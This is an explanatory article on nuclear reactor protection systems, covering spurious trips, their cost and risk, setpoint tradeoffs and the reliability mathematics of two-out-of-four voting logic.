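# Spurious reactor trips, voting logic and the tradeoff between safety and availability

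## What a reactor trip is and how a protection system can go wrong

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor by inserting its control rods. A power reactor makes heat from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction dies out when all the rods are in the core. Full insertion takes a few seconds, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The plant stops making electricity almost at once, but it still has to cool the fuel, which continues to give off some heat.

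Operators can trip a reactor by hand with switches in the control room, and every plant also has an automatic reactor protection system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, trains its staff on the version built by the manufacturer Westinghouse. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the system is meant to trip the reactor if conditions exceed safe operating limits and to start emergency equipment if an accident happens.

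Plant owners also care about availability, the share of time a plant can produce power. Every trip lowers it, whether or not the reactor was in danger. So a protection system has to shut the reactor down when there is danger and leave it running when there is none, and most of the engineering difficulty comes from meeting both requirements.

### From sensor to falling rods

One example of a protection signal is the water pressure in a pressurised-water reactor, where water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank on the circuit, the pressuriser, keeps the pressure steady, and four sensors measure it there. Each sensor begins a channel, an independent chain of sensor, electronics and comparison with a preset value. The NRC manual labels the channels red, white, blue and yellow. Each channel has its own power supply, and designers route the wiring through separate cable trays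 and openings in the containment wall so that damage to one channel need not affect the others.

The red sensor produces an electrical signal that varies with the pressure. The signal goes to a bistable, an electronic switch that compares it with the setpoint, the measured value at which the channel signals for a trip. In the manual's example, the setpoint is 2,385 pounds per square inch. The bistable's output stays on below the setpoint and drops to zero once the reading passes it.

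Until then the output had been powering two relays, one in each of two independent sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. When the relays lose power, each opens a contact in its own train. The reactor does not trip yet, because this signal requires two out of four channels (2oo4), and current still flows through the other contacts. If the white channel's reading also passes the setpoint, a second contact opens in each train, and the two open contacts together break the circuit.

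That circuit had been powering a coil that holds a large switch, the reactor trip breaker, closed. With no current in the coil, the breaker springs open. Two of these breakers, one for each train, are in series on the line that powers the rod drives, so opening either one cuts power to all the drives. The drives then release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight. A Westinghouse reactor has 40 to 60 clusters of rods, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, an engineering summary of the reactor protection system (RPS). About 70 per cent of the systems it covers use solid-state cards instead of relays in the logic, but the sequence is the same.

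The two-out-of-four rule is common but not universal. Of the sixteen trip signals in that summary, the one for high water level in the pressuriser requires two out of three sensors, and the one from the neutron detectors that protect the reactor during startup requires only one out of two.

Every part of this chain carries current during normal operation, and the trip happens when the current stops. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip. The reason for it, according to the NRC manual, is that loss of input power is the most likely way for a protection system to fail, and US design criteria require that the system then end up in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. A blown fuse, a cut cable or a dead power supply has the same effect on the logic as high pressure. If a channel needed current to signal, a dead channel would look exactly like a healthy one that had detected no problem.

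The emergency pumps and valves work the opposite way. The NRC's *Issue 115* explains that the logic has to supply 48 volts to a relay before anything starts, so a power failure in that part of the system starts nothing.

The drawback of de-energise-to-trip is that many ordinary breakdowns make a shutdown more likely. Every rod drops if a breaker's coil loses power through what the NRC manual calls "incorrect testing, or any other cause". Designers therefore take care to keep the current steady. The safety report for STP 3 and 4, two boiling-water reactors planned for the South Texas Project, specifies batteries with at least two hours' capacity, partly so that a brief electrical disturbance in the switchyard does not scram the reactor.

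The principle does not cover every fault, because a breaker is mechanical and can stick. On 22 February 1983, and again three days later, both trip breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey stayed closed after the protection system had signalled for a trip. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to improper maintenance, which had left the undervoltage relays that should have opened the breakers badly worn. Both times the operators tripped the reactor by hand. In later Westinghouse systems the automatic signal also energises a second coil that forces the breaker open, so the breaker now opens if the first coil loses current or the second receives it.

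### The two failures

Salem is an example of a failure to trip, in which the protection system does not shut the reactor down when a safety limit is threatened. The opposite failure is a false trip, which is any trip that occurs when the reactor is not heading toward a safety limit, whatever the cause.

| | The reactor trips | The reactor keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Heading toward a safety limit | Needed trip | Failure to trip |
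| Not heading toward one | False trip | Normal operation |

The columns of this table are easy to fill in, since anyone in the control room can see whether the rods have dropped. The rows are harder because engineers have to judge afterwards whether the reactor was really heading toward a limit, using recorded readings and calculations of what would have happened next. Sometimes they cannot settle it.

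A false trip is obvious when it happens, but failures to trip are so rare that engineers mostly have to calculate how often they happen. In *Reliability Study*, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) used about 15,000 event records from American Westinghouse reactors, covering 1984 to 1995, to estimate how often each component fails. They then combined the components in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures would defeat the whole system. For the most common design they studied, they estimated about 2.2 failures per 100,000 demands, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 0.6 to 5.7. Counting operators' ability to notice the failure and trip the reactor by hand lowers the estimate to about 0.55 per 100,000. A reactor that trips a few times a year would need thousands of years to produce one such failure, so no plant can check the estimate against its own history.

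(Eide and colleagues call this figure the system's "unavailability". They mean the chance that the protection system fails when the plant needs it. That has nothing to do with the availability of the plant, and a protection system that tripped the reactor every afternoon could score very well on it.)

They also sort component failures into "fail-safe" ones, which leave the safety function intact, and "non-fail-safe" ones, which harm it. A bistable failure is fail-safe if the output goes dead and non-fail-safe if it sticks on. A fail-safe failure in one channel still brings the reactor a step closer to a false trip.

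### Where false trips come from

The simplest cause of an unnecessary trip is a failed instrument. While a Westinghouse reactor is starting up, two source-range detectors measure neutrons at very low power, and a high reading on either one trips the reactor. If one detector fails and reads high, the rods drop although the neutron level never changed. The narrower term "spurious trip" refers to cases like this, where the trip signal itself was wrong. One bad instrument cannot cause a trip on a two-out-of-four signal, which is much of the reason for having four.

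People also cause false trips while testing the system. To test a pressure channel, a technician first puts its output into the tripped state and then feeds in an artificial signal. Once the output is tripped, any one of the other three channels can complete the vote, so a mistake on a second channel, such as opening the wrong cabinet, trips a reactor that was running normally. Putting a startup detector into test without first switching it to bypass (taking it out of the vote) trips the reactor directly. An alarm sounds in the control room if a technician takes the steps for an ordinary channel in the wrong order, so the designers evidently expected that mistake.

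A larger group of trips begins in ordinary plant equipment outside the protection system. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, found that feedwater events accounted for more reactor trips than anything else in the period it examined, with trips of the protection system itself second. Feedwater is the water the plant boils to drive its turbine. If one feedwater pump stops, the water level in the steam generators falls, and the protection system trips the reactor on low level. The instruments have read the level correctly, but the low-level trip is meant to anticipate a loss of cooling, so it comes well before any damage is near. In some of these events the plant could have kept running at reduced power, and the report proposes control systems that would cut power automatically after a pump stops and so avoid some of these trips. Other feedwater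 trips are necessary, because a reactor that loses all its feedwater needs to shut down.

Operators also trip reactors by hand as a precaution. The NRC's guidance on which events plants must report describes a boiling-water reactor where a breaker fault stopped both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. This type of reactor can develop power swings in that condition, and the plant's written procedure required a scram, which the staff carried out without complications. If no swings were developing, the trip was false, but the scram removed the conditions in which anyone could have found out. The scram was still the right decision given what the operators knew, as are many false trips of this kind.

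Operators sometimes decide not to trip the reactor. In another of the NRC's examples, maintenance workers accidentally pulled an instrument line out of its fitting, and cooling water leaked from the reactor at an estimated 70 to 80 gallons a minute. The control room staff started a second pump to make up the loss, monitored the water level, and decided a trip was unnecessary. The workers stopped the leak by closing the valves. A more cautious crew might have tripped the reactor, which would have been a false trip.

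### Why "invalid actuation" means less than "false trip"

The NRC guidance uses the term "invalid actuation," which sounds like it means a spurious trip. Under that guidance, an actuation is valid if it results from a valid signal or if someone started it on purpose outside a planned test. A valid signal arises from actual plant conditions that meet the requirements for starting the system. All other actuations are invalid.

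A trip is valid if the signal behind it was true, whether or not the plant needed to trip. A spurious trip from a failed detector is invalid. A low-level trip after a feedwater pump stops is valid even if the plant could easily have coped without it, because the level did reach the setpoint. A precautionary manual trip is valid by definition. Testing errors can cause either valid or invalid actuations. In one of the NRC's examples, a technician caused a short circuit during a calibration, which cut the power to an essential electrical supply and started an emergency diesel generator. The start was unintended but valid, because the supply really had lost power. In another case, the water level fell, for reasons unknown at the time, in a reactor that was already shut down with all its rods in. The resulting scram signal was valid even though there were no rods left to insert.

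This makes sense for a regulator who wants to know whether the instruments work, but it means a count of invalid actuations would leave out the feedwater trips and the precautionary ones. For running reactors, the NRC avoids the problem by requiring a report within four hours of any unplanned scram, valid or not. It does so because protection systems should work properly when called upon and "should not be challenged frequently or unnecessarily".

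### One setpoint against both failures

With only one channel, moving the setpoint to make a false signal less likely makes a missed one more likely. Let *n* be the pressure in normal running, *L* the pressure by which a trip must have come, and *s* the setpoint between them. Instrument error causes a false signal in normal running if the channel reads too high by *s* − *n* or more, and a missed signal at *L* if it reads too low by more than *L* − *s*. These two margins add up to *L* − *n*, whatever the setpoint. Raising the setpoint from 2,385 to 2,400 pounds per square inch adds 15 pounds per square inch to the margin against a false signal and takes the same amount from the margin against a missed one.

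In practice there is less room than that. Pressure varies a little in normal operation, which reduces the lower margin. Pressure also keeps rising while the instrument responds, and the instrument's setpoint drifts between calibrations. The STP safety report allows for instrument error, response time and drift in the margins around its trip settings. It calls for choosing limits with enough margin to avoid a spurious scram, then checking by analysis that the release of radioactive material after a gross failure of the fuel or the pressure boundary would stay within acceptable bounds.

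The same report gives the example of a trip on high radiation near the steam lines, which can be a sign of badly damaged fuel. The setpoint had to be far enough above background radiation to avoid spurious scrams, yet low enough to detect a large release promptly. The designers dropped this trip for the two Texas units, and its entry now reads "Not Used". Removing a trip has the same effect as setting it too high to ever be reached, which prevents real trips as well as false ones.

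## What a false trip costs in money and in safety

A false trip costs the owner the value of the electricity the reactor would otherwise have made before it returned to full power. It also adds a small chance of an accident, because a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling and the cooling equipment can fail.

### Lost output

After a trip, the crew has to find out why the reactor tripped, then repair and test whatever broke, before pulling the rods back out. Xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly, can also delay the restart. A running reactor produces it, but neutrons destroy most of it as it forms. After a trip there are hardly any neutrons left to do that, while iodine already in the fuel goes on decaying into xenon, so the xenon builds up to a peak roughly ten hours after the trip. If the fuel is near the end of its life, the crew may have to wait a day or so for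 the xenon to decay before restarting. After restarting, they raise power in steps, warming up the turbine on the way.

*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* gives a downtime of about two days for trips that follow a sudden loss of the generator's load, such as after a grid fault. Nothing is wrong with the reactor in these cases, so two days is a reasonable figure for a false trip that requires no repairs.

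A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is off for 48 hours loses 48,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of sales. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that American wholesale power will average $52 per MWh in 2026 and $49 in 2027. At $52, the owner loses about $2.5 million in sales.

Two days is also optimistic for trips in general. *Availability Evaluation of a Nuclear-Enabled Microgrid for a Data Center* (Shorthill, Lantgios and Cheng, 2026) gives an average outage of 137.5 hours, or nearly six days, for a pressurised-water reactor after a "general transient", the catch-all category for ordinary trips. Outages last longer when the trip starts with a loss of feedwater or of the heat sink that removes the plant's waste heat.

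| Case | Hours off | Price per MWh | Lost sales for 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 48 | $40 | $1.9 million |
| Two days at the 2026 price | 48 | $52 | $2.5 million |
| Average general transient | 137.5 | $52 | $7.2 million |
| Average loss of feedwater | 188 | $52 | $9.8 million |
| Average loss of heat sink | 341 | $52 | $17.7 million |

A few very long repairs raise these averages, so a typical trip is probably shorter than the average one. The same is true of NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's log of reports to the NRC, in which reactors have taken about 11 days on average over the last five years to return to 95 per cent power. Those 11 days also include time when the plant is selling some power. A false trip with nothing broken probably costs between $2 million and $7 million.

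Trips take up a fairly small share of a plant's year. The rates that Shorthill and colleagues use add up to 1.1 trips and 168 lost hours per reactor per year, or just under 2 per cent of the year, compared with nearly 7 per cent for refuelling. Their trip figures may be too high for today's American plants, since NukeWorker's count is about 41 scrams a year in a fleet of more than 90 reactors.

### Who pays for the missing power

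The owner saves very little while the reactor is off. According to *Costs in Context* (2024), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, a nuclear plant's costs do not vary in proportion to its output. The fuel saved is cheap and the staff must still be paid, so nearly all of the lost revenue is lost profit.

Many plants have also sold their power in advance. After a trip, the owner has to buy replacement power to meet the contract, and NEI reports that this typically costs more than the plant would have earned. The size of the loss doesn't depend on the contract price, because the buyer still pays the owner that price. The owner's loss is the market price of each MWh it has to replace. If the market price averages $150 per MWh in a heatwave, a two-day trip costs $7.2 million.

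The NRC uses a much smaller figure. Its *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* models each regional power market twice, once with every reactor generating and once with one reactor off. It takes the difference in market price between the two runs as the replacement energy cost and multiplies it by the missing output. For 2020, the result ranged from $125 a day for a small reactor in Minnesota to about $69,000 a day for a large one in Connecticut. For the 1,280-megawatt Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, the figure was about $31,000 a day. The unit's lost sales at the 2026 price would be about $1.6 million a day, roughly fifty times as much.

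The two figures measure different things. The NRC figure is the extra amount buyers pay, only on the missing output, because the market price has risen. It excludes the cost of producing the power elsewhere. Guziel (1983), in an earlier framework for the NRC on what society loses when a reactor shuts down, defined net replacement energy cost as the change in production costs. This is much closer to the owner's loss. The replacement plants were slightly too expensive to run before the shutdown, so their production cost per MWh, mostly fuel, is roughly the market price. Society therefore loses nearly as much as the owner does.

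The choice matters because the NRC prepared its estimates partly to judge safety modifications that might require a temporary reactor shutdown. Such a modification is easier to justify when the cost of an outage is lower.

Trips also cause wear on the plant. The metal of the reactor vessel and pipes cools and contracts after a trip and expands again on restart, and designers allow for a limited number of these cycles over the plant's life. Standby pumps and valves also have to operate suddenly. The cost of using up one cycle is hard to estimate, and the figures above leave it out.

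### Why a trip carries a risk of its own

A reactor that makes 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Just after a trip the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of that heat, around 200 megawatts, and a day later it gives off about 15 megawatts. If nothing carries this decay heat away, the water boils off and the fuel melts.

During normal operation, steam carries the reactor's heat to the turbine. When the reactor trips, the turbine stops too, so the steam has to bypass it, and in many plants a separate set of pumps takes over the water supply. The plant has also lost its own generator, so it needs power from the grid, or from its emergency diesels if the grid fails. Unlike the control rods, most of this equipment needs power to work. A core melt would take several failures in a row, but each of them is possible.

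A trip can help cause the plant to lose grid power, because it suddenly removes a large generator from the grid, although a healthy grid normally copes. St. Germain (2014), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*, reports that some American plants attribute over 70 per cent of their overall risk to losing grid power.

Safety analysts use the term "initiating event" for anything that upsets a running plant in this way. The NRC has every unplanned trip at power sorted by the event that started it, as St. Germain describes, and uses the resulting rates in its risk models of American plants. Its staff also look for "precursors", events that brought a plant noticeably closer to core damage. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a reactor trip can be a precursor even if no equipment fails afterwards.

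### How much risk per trip

The tradeoff depends on the conditional core damage probability, the chance that a trip leads to severe fuel damage. *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals* (Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson, 1989), written for the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, uses an estimate of 3.7 in 10 million per spurious trip, derived from a risk study of the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The owners were asking the NRC for a rule that would cause fewer spurious trips, and a higher estimate would have strengthened their case, so they had no obvious reason to pick a low one.

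They then compared this risk with the risk from failures to trip. With all four channels working, they expected 0.29 spurious trips a year, which gives a yearly core melt risk of about 1.1 in 10 million. For failures to trip, they multiplied the chance that the system fails on demand by 0.2 a year, which in effect assumes that a plant with no working protection system would melt its core about once in five years. At Oconee the result was 2 in 10 million, about twice the risk from spurious trips. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a different version of the system, it was 1.8 in a billion, about one-sixtieth of the risk from spurious trips.

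The Davis-Besse comparison depends on an estimate that the system fails only 9 times in a billion demands. Eide and colleagues later estimated about 2.2 failures in 100,000 demands for Westinghouse reactors. In the same calculation, that would give a risk of about 4 in a million a year, some 40 times the risk from spurious trips. The makers and designs differ, so this does not refute the Davis-Besse figure. But an estimate of 9 in a billion leaves very little room for a cause nobody thought of, so I would not put much weight on the claim that false trips are the greater danger.

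The NRC's scram indicator offers a rough cross-check on the risk per scram. *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives upper limits of 6 and 25 unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year's running. Using risk models of a sample of plants, NRC staff matched these limits to rises of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 in core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability of severe fuel damage. Dividing each rise by its number of scrams gives 1.7 in a million and 4 in a million per scram. The NRC does not publish these per-scram figures. The calculation ignores the scrams a normal plant has anyway, and the NRC warns that the change in risk can vary considerably from one plant to another.

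These figures are about 5 to 10 times higher than the Oconee one, probably in part because they cover different events. The NRC's count of scrams includes those that begin with a real breakdown, such as a loss of feedwater, which removes one way of cooling the reactor. After a spurious trip from a bad sensor, everything else should still work. The risk models also differ in age and in the plants they cover. For a false trip, a figure between 4 in 10 million and 4 in a million seems fair, probably towards the lower end when nothing else is broken.

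A false trip makes a plant slightly less safe, but nearly all of its cost is financial. If each scram carried a 2 in a million chance of core damage, the American fleet's 41 scrams a year would produce one case in about 12,000 years. If core damage cost $10 billion, the added risk from one trip would have an expected cost of $20,000, which is less than 1 per cent of the lost sales. At $100 billion, it would be $200,000.

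### When a trip is worth it

Suppose an operator, or a designer choosing a setpoint, assigns probability *p* to the reactor heading toward a safety limit. Let C_false be the cost of a false trip and C_miss the cost of failing to trip when needed. Normal operation counts as zero cost, and so does a needed trip, since the reactor had to shut down anyway.

Tripping costs C_false if there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Carrying on costs C_miss if there was danger, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Tripping is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

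*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false trip costs $2 million and a miss costs $10 billion, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. It is worth accepting almost 5,000 false trips to catch one real danger, because 5,000 false trips would cost the same $10 billion. At $7.2 million, the figure for an average general transient, the threshold is about 1 in 1,400.

C_miss is much harder to estimate than C_false because a missed trip doesn't always lead to an accident. Operators may notice it, as they did at Salem, and other safety systems may prevent an accident. If only one miss in ten led to a $10 billion accident, C_miss would be $1 billion and the threshold about 1 in 500. If the accident were as bad as the worst on record, the threshold would be much lower.

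The formula also leaves out who pays. The owner bears the lost sales, but much of the cost of a serious accident falls on nearby residents and taxpayers. An owner who expected to bear only $2 billion of the $10 billion would get a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and so would keep running in some cases where a trip would be better for society as a whole. A regulator could err the other way and set the threshold too low. A two-day outage at South Texas Unit 1 costs about $62,000 on the NRC's replacement energy measure, and using that figure as C_false would give a threshold of about 1 in 160,000.

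The calculation also leaves out the risk that the trip itself adds. Counting that risk adds $20,000 to the cost of a false trip, which hardly moves the threshold. It matters more to someone who cares only about safety. If a trip carries a 2 in a million chance of core damage, and a missed danger would certainly damage the core, then tripping reduces the risk when *p* is above 1 in 500,000 and increases it when *p* is below that. Between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 5,000, someone who counts only safety would trip the reactor, while someone who also counts the money would leave it running.

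Finally, the rule treats the decision as a single choice between two options, but operators can often reduce power or wait a few minutes for another reading. Rothwell and Rust (1995) modelled a utility that decides in every period, from signals about the state of its reactor, whether to run it, shut it down for maintenance or refuelling, or close it permanently. In their model, maintenance during refuelling lowers the risk of later forced outages, so time spent shut down has some benefit.

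Designers settle most of these questions before an emergency, when they choose the setpoints and decide how many channels have to agree. The rule is useful for checking their choices, for example when one channel signals for a trip and the other three read normal. When Enzinna and colleagues surveyed the Babcock & Wilcox plants, four reactors had records of lone signals like this. There had been five since 1984, or 0.23 per reactor per year, caused by loose connections, failed power supplies and a signal spike. Suppose that a real danger arises once a year and that the three other channels all miss it one time in 100,000. A lone signal would be real about once in 23,000 times. That is below the threshold of 1 in 5,000, so the reactor should keep running. But if a miss cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 50,000, and the same signal would justify a trip. When a second channel agrees,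 the decision depends much less on the costs, because two independent channels rarely give the same false signal at once.

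## How two-out-of-four voting works

A k-out-of-n voting rule, written koon, trips the reactor when at least k of its n channels signal for a trip. The choice of k and n affects how often the system misses a real danger and how often failed instruments trip the reactor needlessly. Reactor engineers have long calculated both rates together. Tashjian (1971), in *Sensitivity Analysis of a Two-Out-of-Four Coincidence Logic Reactor Protective System*, modelled both "spurious trip" and "no trip" at the reactor maker Combustion Engineering.

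Let *q* be the probability that a channel fails to signal when it should, *L* the number of false signals it gives per year, and *T* the time a false signal lasts before the staff clear it. The formulas below assume that all the channels are alike and that a fault in one does not make a fault in another more likely. Real channels share some faults, so real systems perform worse than the formulas predict.

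### Failure to trip

Under 1oo2, one working channel is enough to trip the reactor, so the system fails only if both channels fail, which has probability *q*². Under 2oo2, both channels have to work, so the system fails if either channel fails, which has a probability of about 2*q*.

Under 2oo3, any two failures defeat the system. Three channels form three pairs, each with probability *q*² of failing together, which gives 3*q*².

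Under 2oo4, the reactor still trips if two channels fail, because the other two can complete the vote. The system fails only when at least three channels fail. There are four ways to pick three channels out of four, so the probability is about 4*q*³. The exact expression is 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴, where the last term is the probability that all four fail. At *q* = 0.01 the approximation is less than 1 per cent too high.

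### Spurious trips

Under 1oo2 any false signal trips the reactor, so the false signals of the two channels add up to 2*L* spurious trips a year.

When the rule requires two signals, a spurious trip occurs only if a second false signal arrives while the first is still present. Each of the four channels in a 2oo4 system gives *L* false signals a year, so a first false signal appears 4*L* times a year. During the time *T* that it lasts, each of the other three channels has a probability of about *LT* of also giving a false signal. The rate of spurious trips is therefore 4*L* × 3*LT*, or 12*L*²*T*. The same reasoning gives 3*L* × 2*LT* = 6*L*²*T* for 2oo3 and 2*L* × *LT* = 2*L*²*T* for 2oo2.

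Counting pairs of channels also gives the 12. Four channels form six pairs, and each pair produces 2*L*²*T* spurious trips a year. Some plants build the vote from these pairs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes six sets of relay contacts, called logic matrices, each joining two of the four channels in a two-out-of-two vote.

### The two measures side by side

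The table uses *q* = 0.01, *L* = 0.1 a year and *T* = 8 hours, which is about 0.0009 of a year. A "demand" is an occasion when the reactor needs to trip. The last column assumes one demand a year and the earlier costs of $2 million for a false trip and $10 billion for a missed one.

| Rule | Failure to trip, per demand | Spurious trips, per year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *q* = 1 in 100 | *L* = 1 in 10 | $100 million |
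| 1oo2 | *q*² = 1 in 10,000 | 2*L* = 1 in 5 | $1.4 million |
| 2oo2 | 2*q* = 1 in 50 | 2*L*²*T* = 1 in 55,000 | $200 million |
| 2oo3 | 3*q*² = 3 in 10,000 | 6*L*²*T* = 1 in 18,000 | $3 million |
| 2oo4 | 4*q*³ = 4 in a million | 12*L*²*T* = 1 in 9,000 | $40,000 |

The dollar figures are useful only for ranking the voting rules, because they count every missed vote as a missed trip. Most dangers disturb several quantities, and according to the NRC manual, one or more different protection functions would generally trip the reactor before the consequences became intolerable.

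Like moving a setpoint, going from one channel to 1oo2 or 2oo2 reduces either missed dangers or spurious trips but increases the other. 2oo4 reduces both. It is 2,500 times less likely than a single channel to miss a real danger and causes about 900 times fewer spurious trips.

Two-out-of-four voting can improve both safety and availability because real danger and instrument faults affect the four channels differently. High pressure in the reactor should push all four readings over the setpoint together, while independent faults normally produce false signals one at a time. Requiring two signals therefore allows the reactor to trip even with two dead channels, and keeps a single false signal from tripping it.

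The advantage on failures to trip holds for any *q* below about 0.77, so even poor channels would benefit. The advantage on spurious trips holds only if false signals are cleared quickly. The spurious trip rate, 12*L*²*T*, is smaller than *L* only if *LT* is less than one-twelfth, so for *L* = 0.1 a false signal must last less than ten months. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, a paper for safety engineers in the chemical industry, puts typical repair times for detected failures below 100 hours. At 100 hours, the 2oo4 system has a spurious trip about once in 730 years.

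A table in PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, shows the effect of slower repair. Its formulas assume that a false signal lasts, on average, half the interval between tests, or six months with yearly tests. The 2oo4 formula then gives 0.06 spurious trips a year, not much better than the single channel's 0.1. Avoiding spurious trips therefore depends heavily on the alarm that reports a lone tripped channel and on the technician who responds to it.

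### Why plants pay for a fourth channel

Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting already does well on both safety and availability. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the general rule: a k-out-of-n (koon) system tolerates n − k dangerous faults, which keep a channel from signalling a trip when it should, and k − 1 spurious faults, which make a channel signal a trip when it shouldn't. So 2oo3 tolerates one of each, and 2oo4 tolerates two dangerous faults and one spurious one.

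The only benefit of the fourth channel is therefore that failures to trip become 75 times less likely. Spurious trips become twice as frequent, but a change from once in 18,000 years to once in 9,000 makes no difference to an owner. At the costs in the table, the fourth channel is worth about $3 million a year.

The stronger reason is the single-failure requirement in US rules. Criterion 21 of the NRC's General Design Criteria requires that no single failure cause the loss of the protection function. It also requires that taking any channel out of service not remove the required minimum redundancy, unless the designer can otherwise show that the system remains acceptably reliable. Two standards from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, turn this into detailed requirements. Older plants followed IEEE 279, from 1971, and the STP safety report replaces it with its successor, IEEE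 603. IEEE 603 also requires designers to assume that every identifiable fault that testing could not reveal is already present when the single failure happens.

The requirement concerns only failures to trip. A one-out-of-two (1oo2) system meets it, although one faulty instrument can shut the plant down. A two-out-of-two (2oo2) system rarely trips falsely but does not meet the requirement. Plants go beyond 1oo2 mainly to avoid false trips.

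When one channel of a 2oo4 system is out for testing or repair, the remaining three can vote 2oo3, which still tolerates either one dead channel or one false signal. A 2oo3 system that loses a channel can tolerate only one of these faults. If the two remaining channels vote 2oo2, one dead channel blocks the trip. If the staff leave the missing channel in the tripped state, the other two vote 1oo2, and one false signal shuts the plant down.

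A fourth channel also helps when one fault both disables a channel and creates the danger. Plants often use one sensor for both protection and routine control. Suppose a water-level sensor that guides the feedwater control sticks at a high reading. The control system cuts the feedwater, the real level falls, and the stuck channel never signals low level. According to the NRC manual, the protection system must then withstand another, independent failure. After that second failure, a 2oo3 system would have only one working channel and could not trip, while a 2oo4 system would have the two it needs.

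A fifth channel would lower the failure probability to 5*q*⁴, or 5 in 100 million. But the actual reduction would be much smaller, because faults that affect several channels at once are far more likely than independent failures of four channels.

### The formulas in the industrial standards

The value of *q* is an average over the time between tests. A hidden fault can appear at any time after a test and stays until the next one. Let λ be the yearly rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T*₁ the interval between tests. A channel's probability of being dead rises from zero just after a test to λ*T*₁ just before the next, so its average, *q*, is λ*T*₁/2. A rate of 0.02 faults a year with yearly tests gives *q* = 0.01.

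If the staff test all four channels on the same day, the channels' failure probabilities peak together. The 2oo4 failure probability at time *t* after the test is 4(λ*t*)³. In the example, it reaches 32 in a million just before the next test. Its average over the year is (λ*T*₁)³, or 8*q*³, which is 8 in a million. The short formula gives 4 in a million because it averages each channel's failure probability separately before multiplying. Testing the channels on different days would lower the 2oo4 average.

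The same averaging changes *q*² to 4*q*²/3 for 1oo2 and 3*q*² to 4*q*² for 2oo3. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives both results, and the general formula in Ye gives the 8*q*³ for 2oo4.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a longer form. Its formula for 1oo2, as it appears in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), is:

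2[(1 − β_D)λ_DD + (1 − β)λ_DU]² *t*_CE *t*_GE + β_D λ_DD MTTR + β λ_DU (*T*₁/2 + MRT)

Here λ_DU is the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until a test, and λ_DD is the rate of dangerous faults that the equipment's own checks find at once. *t*_CE and *t*_GE are the average downtimes for one channel and for the pair. MTTR is the time to restore a channel after the checks find a fault, and MRT is the repair time after a test finds one. The two β factors are the fractions of faults that affect both channels together.

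The long formula reduces to the short one if there are no shared faults, no self-detected faults and repair is instant. In that case *t*_CE becomes *T*₁/2 and *t*_GE becomes *T*₁/3, which gives λ²*T*₁²/3, or 4*q*²/3. For 2oo3 the leading 2 becomes a 6, which gives 4*q*². The standard has no ready formula for 2oo4 and, according to Ye, no general one for other values of k and n.

The standard's formulas rest on assumptions that only partly fit a reactor. They describe a safety function that the plant needs less than once a year. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* sets this condition for using this kind of average, and American reactors meet it, averaging less than one scram a year each. The standard also assumes, in a passage quoted in Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, that self-checks only report faults and do not change the vote. Reactor systems often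 do change it, for example from 2oo4 to 2oo3 when staff bypass a channel.

The IEC standards give no formula for spurious trips, even though IEC 61511, the version for refineries and chemical plants, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye writes that the limit protects both production and safety. Operators who see too many spurious trips stop trusting the system and may bypass it, and each restart gives them another chance to make a mistake.

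Engineers often take formulas from a technical report by the International Society of Automation (ISA), but Ye found that its formula for 2oo4 is wrong. A 2oo4 system avoids a spurious trip only if at least three of its four channels give no false signal, so for this purpose it behaves as a 3oo4 system. The ISA report omits this conversion, which amounts to assuming that a spurious trip takes three false signals instead of two. The rate would then be 12*L*³*T*², or about 1 in 100 million a year with the table's numbers, which is some 10,000 times too low.

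Lundteigen and Rausand compare three published sets of formulas, including one from ISA. All three leave out the 12*L*²*T* term and keep only the term for shared faults, which is usually much larger.

### Which signals have to agree

A reactor's protection system measures many quantities, and its designers have to decide whether the two signals needed for a trip must be for the same quantity. Under local coincidence they must, so a high-pressure signal from the red channel counts only together with a high-pressure signal from another channel. Under global coincidence, each channel trips as a whole when any of its readings passes a setpoint, and any two tripped channels shut the reactor down. A false pressure signal in the red channel and a false water-level signal in the blue one would trip the reactor under global coincidence but not under local coincidence.

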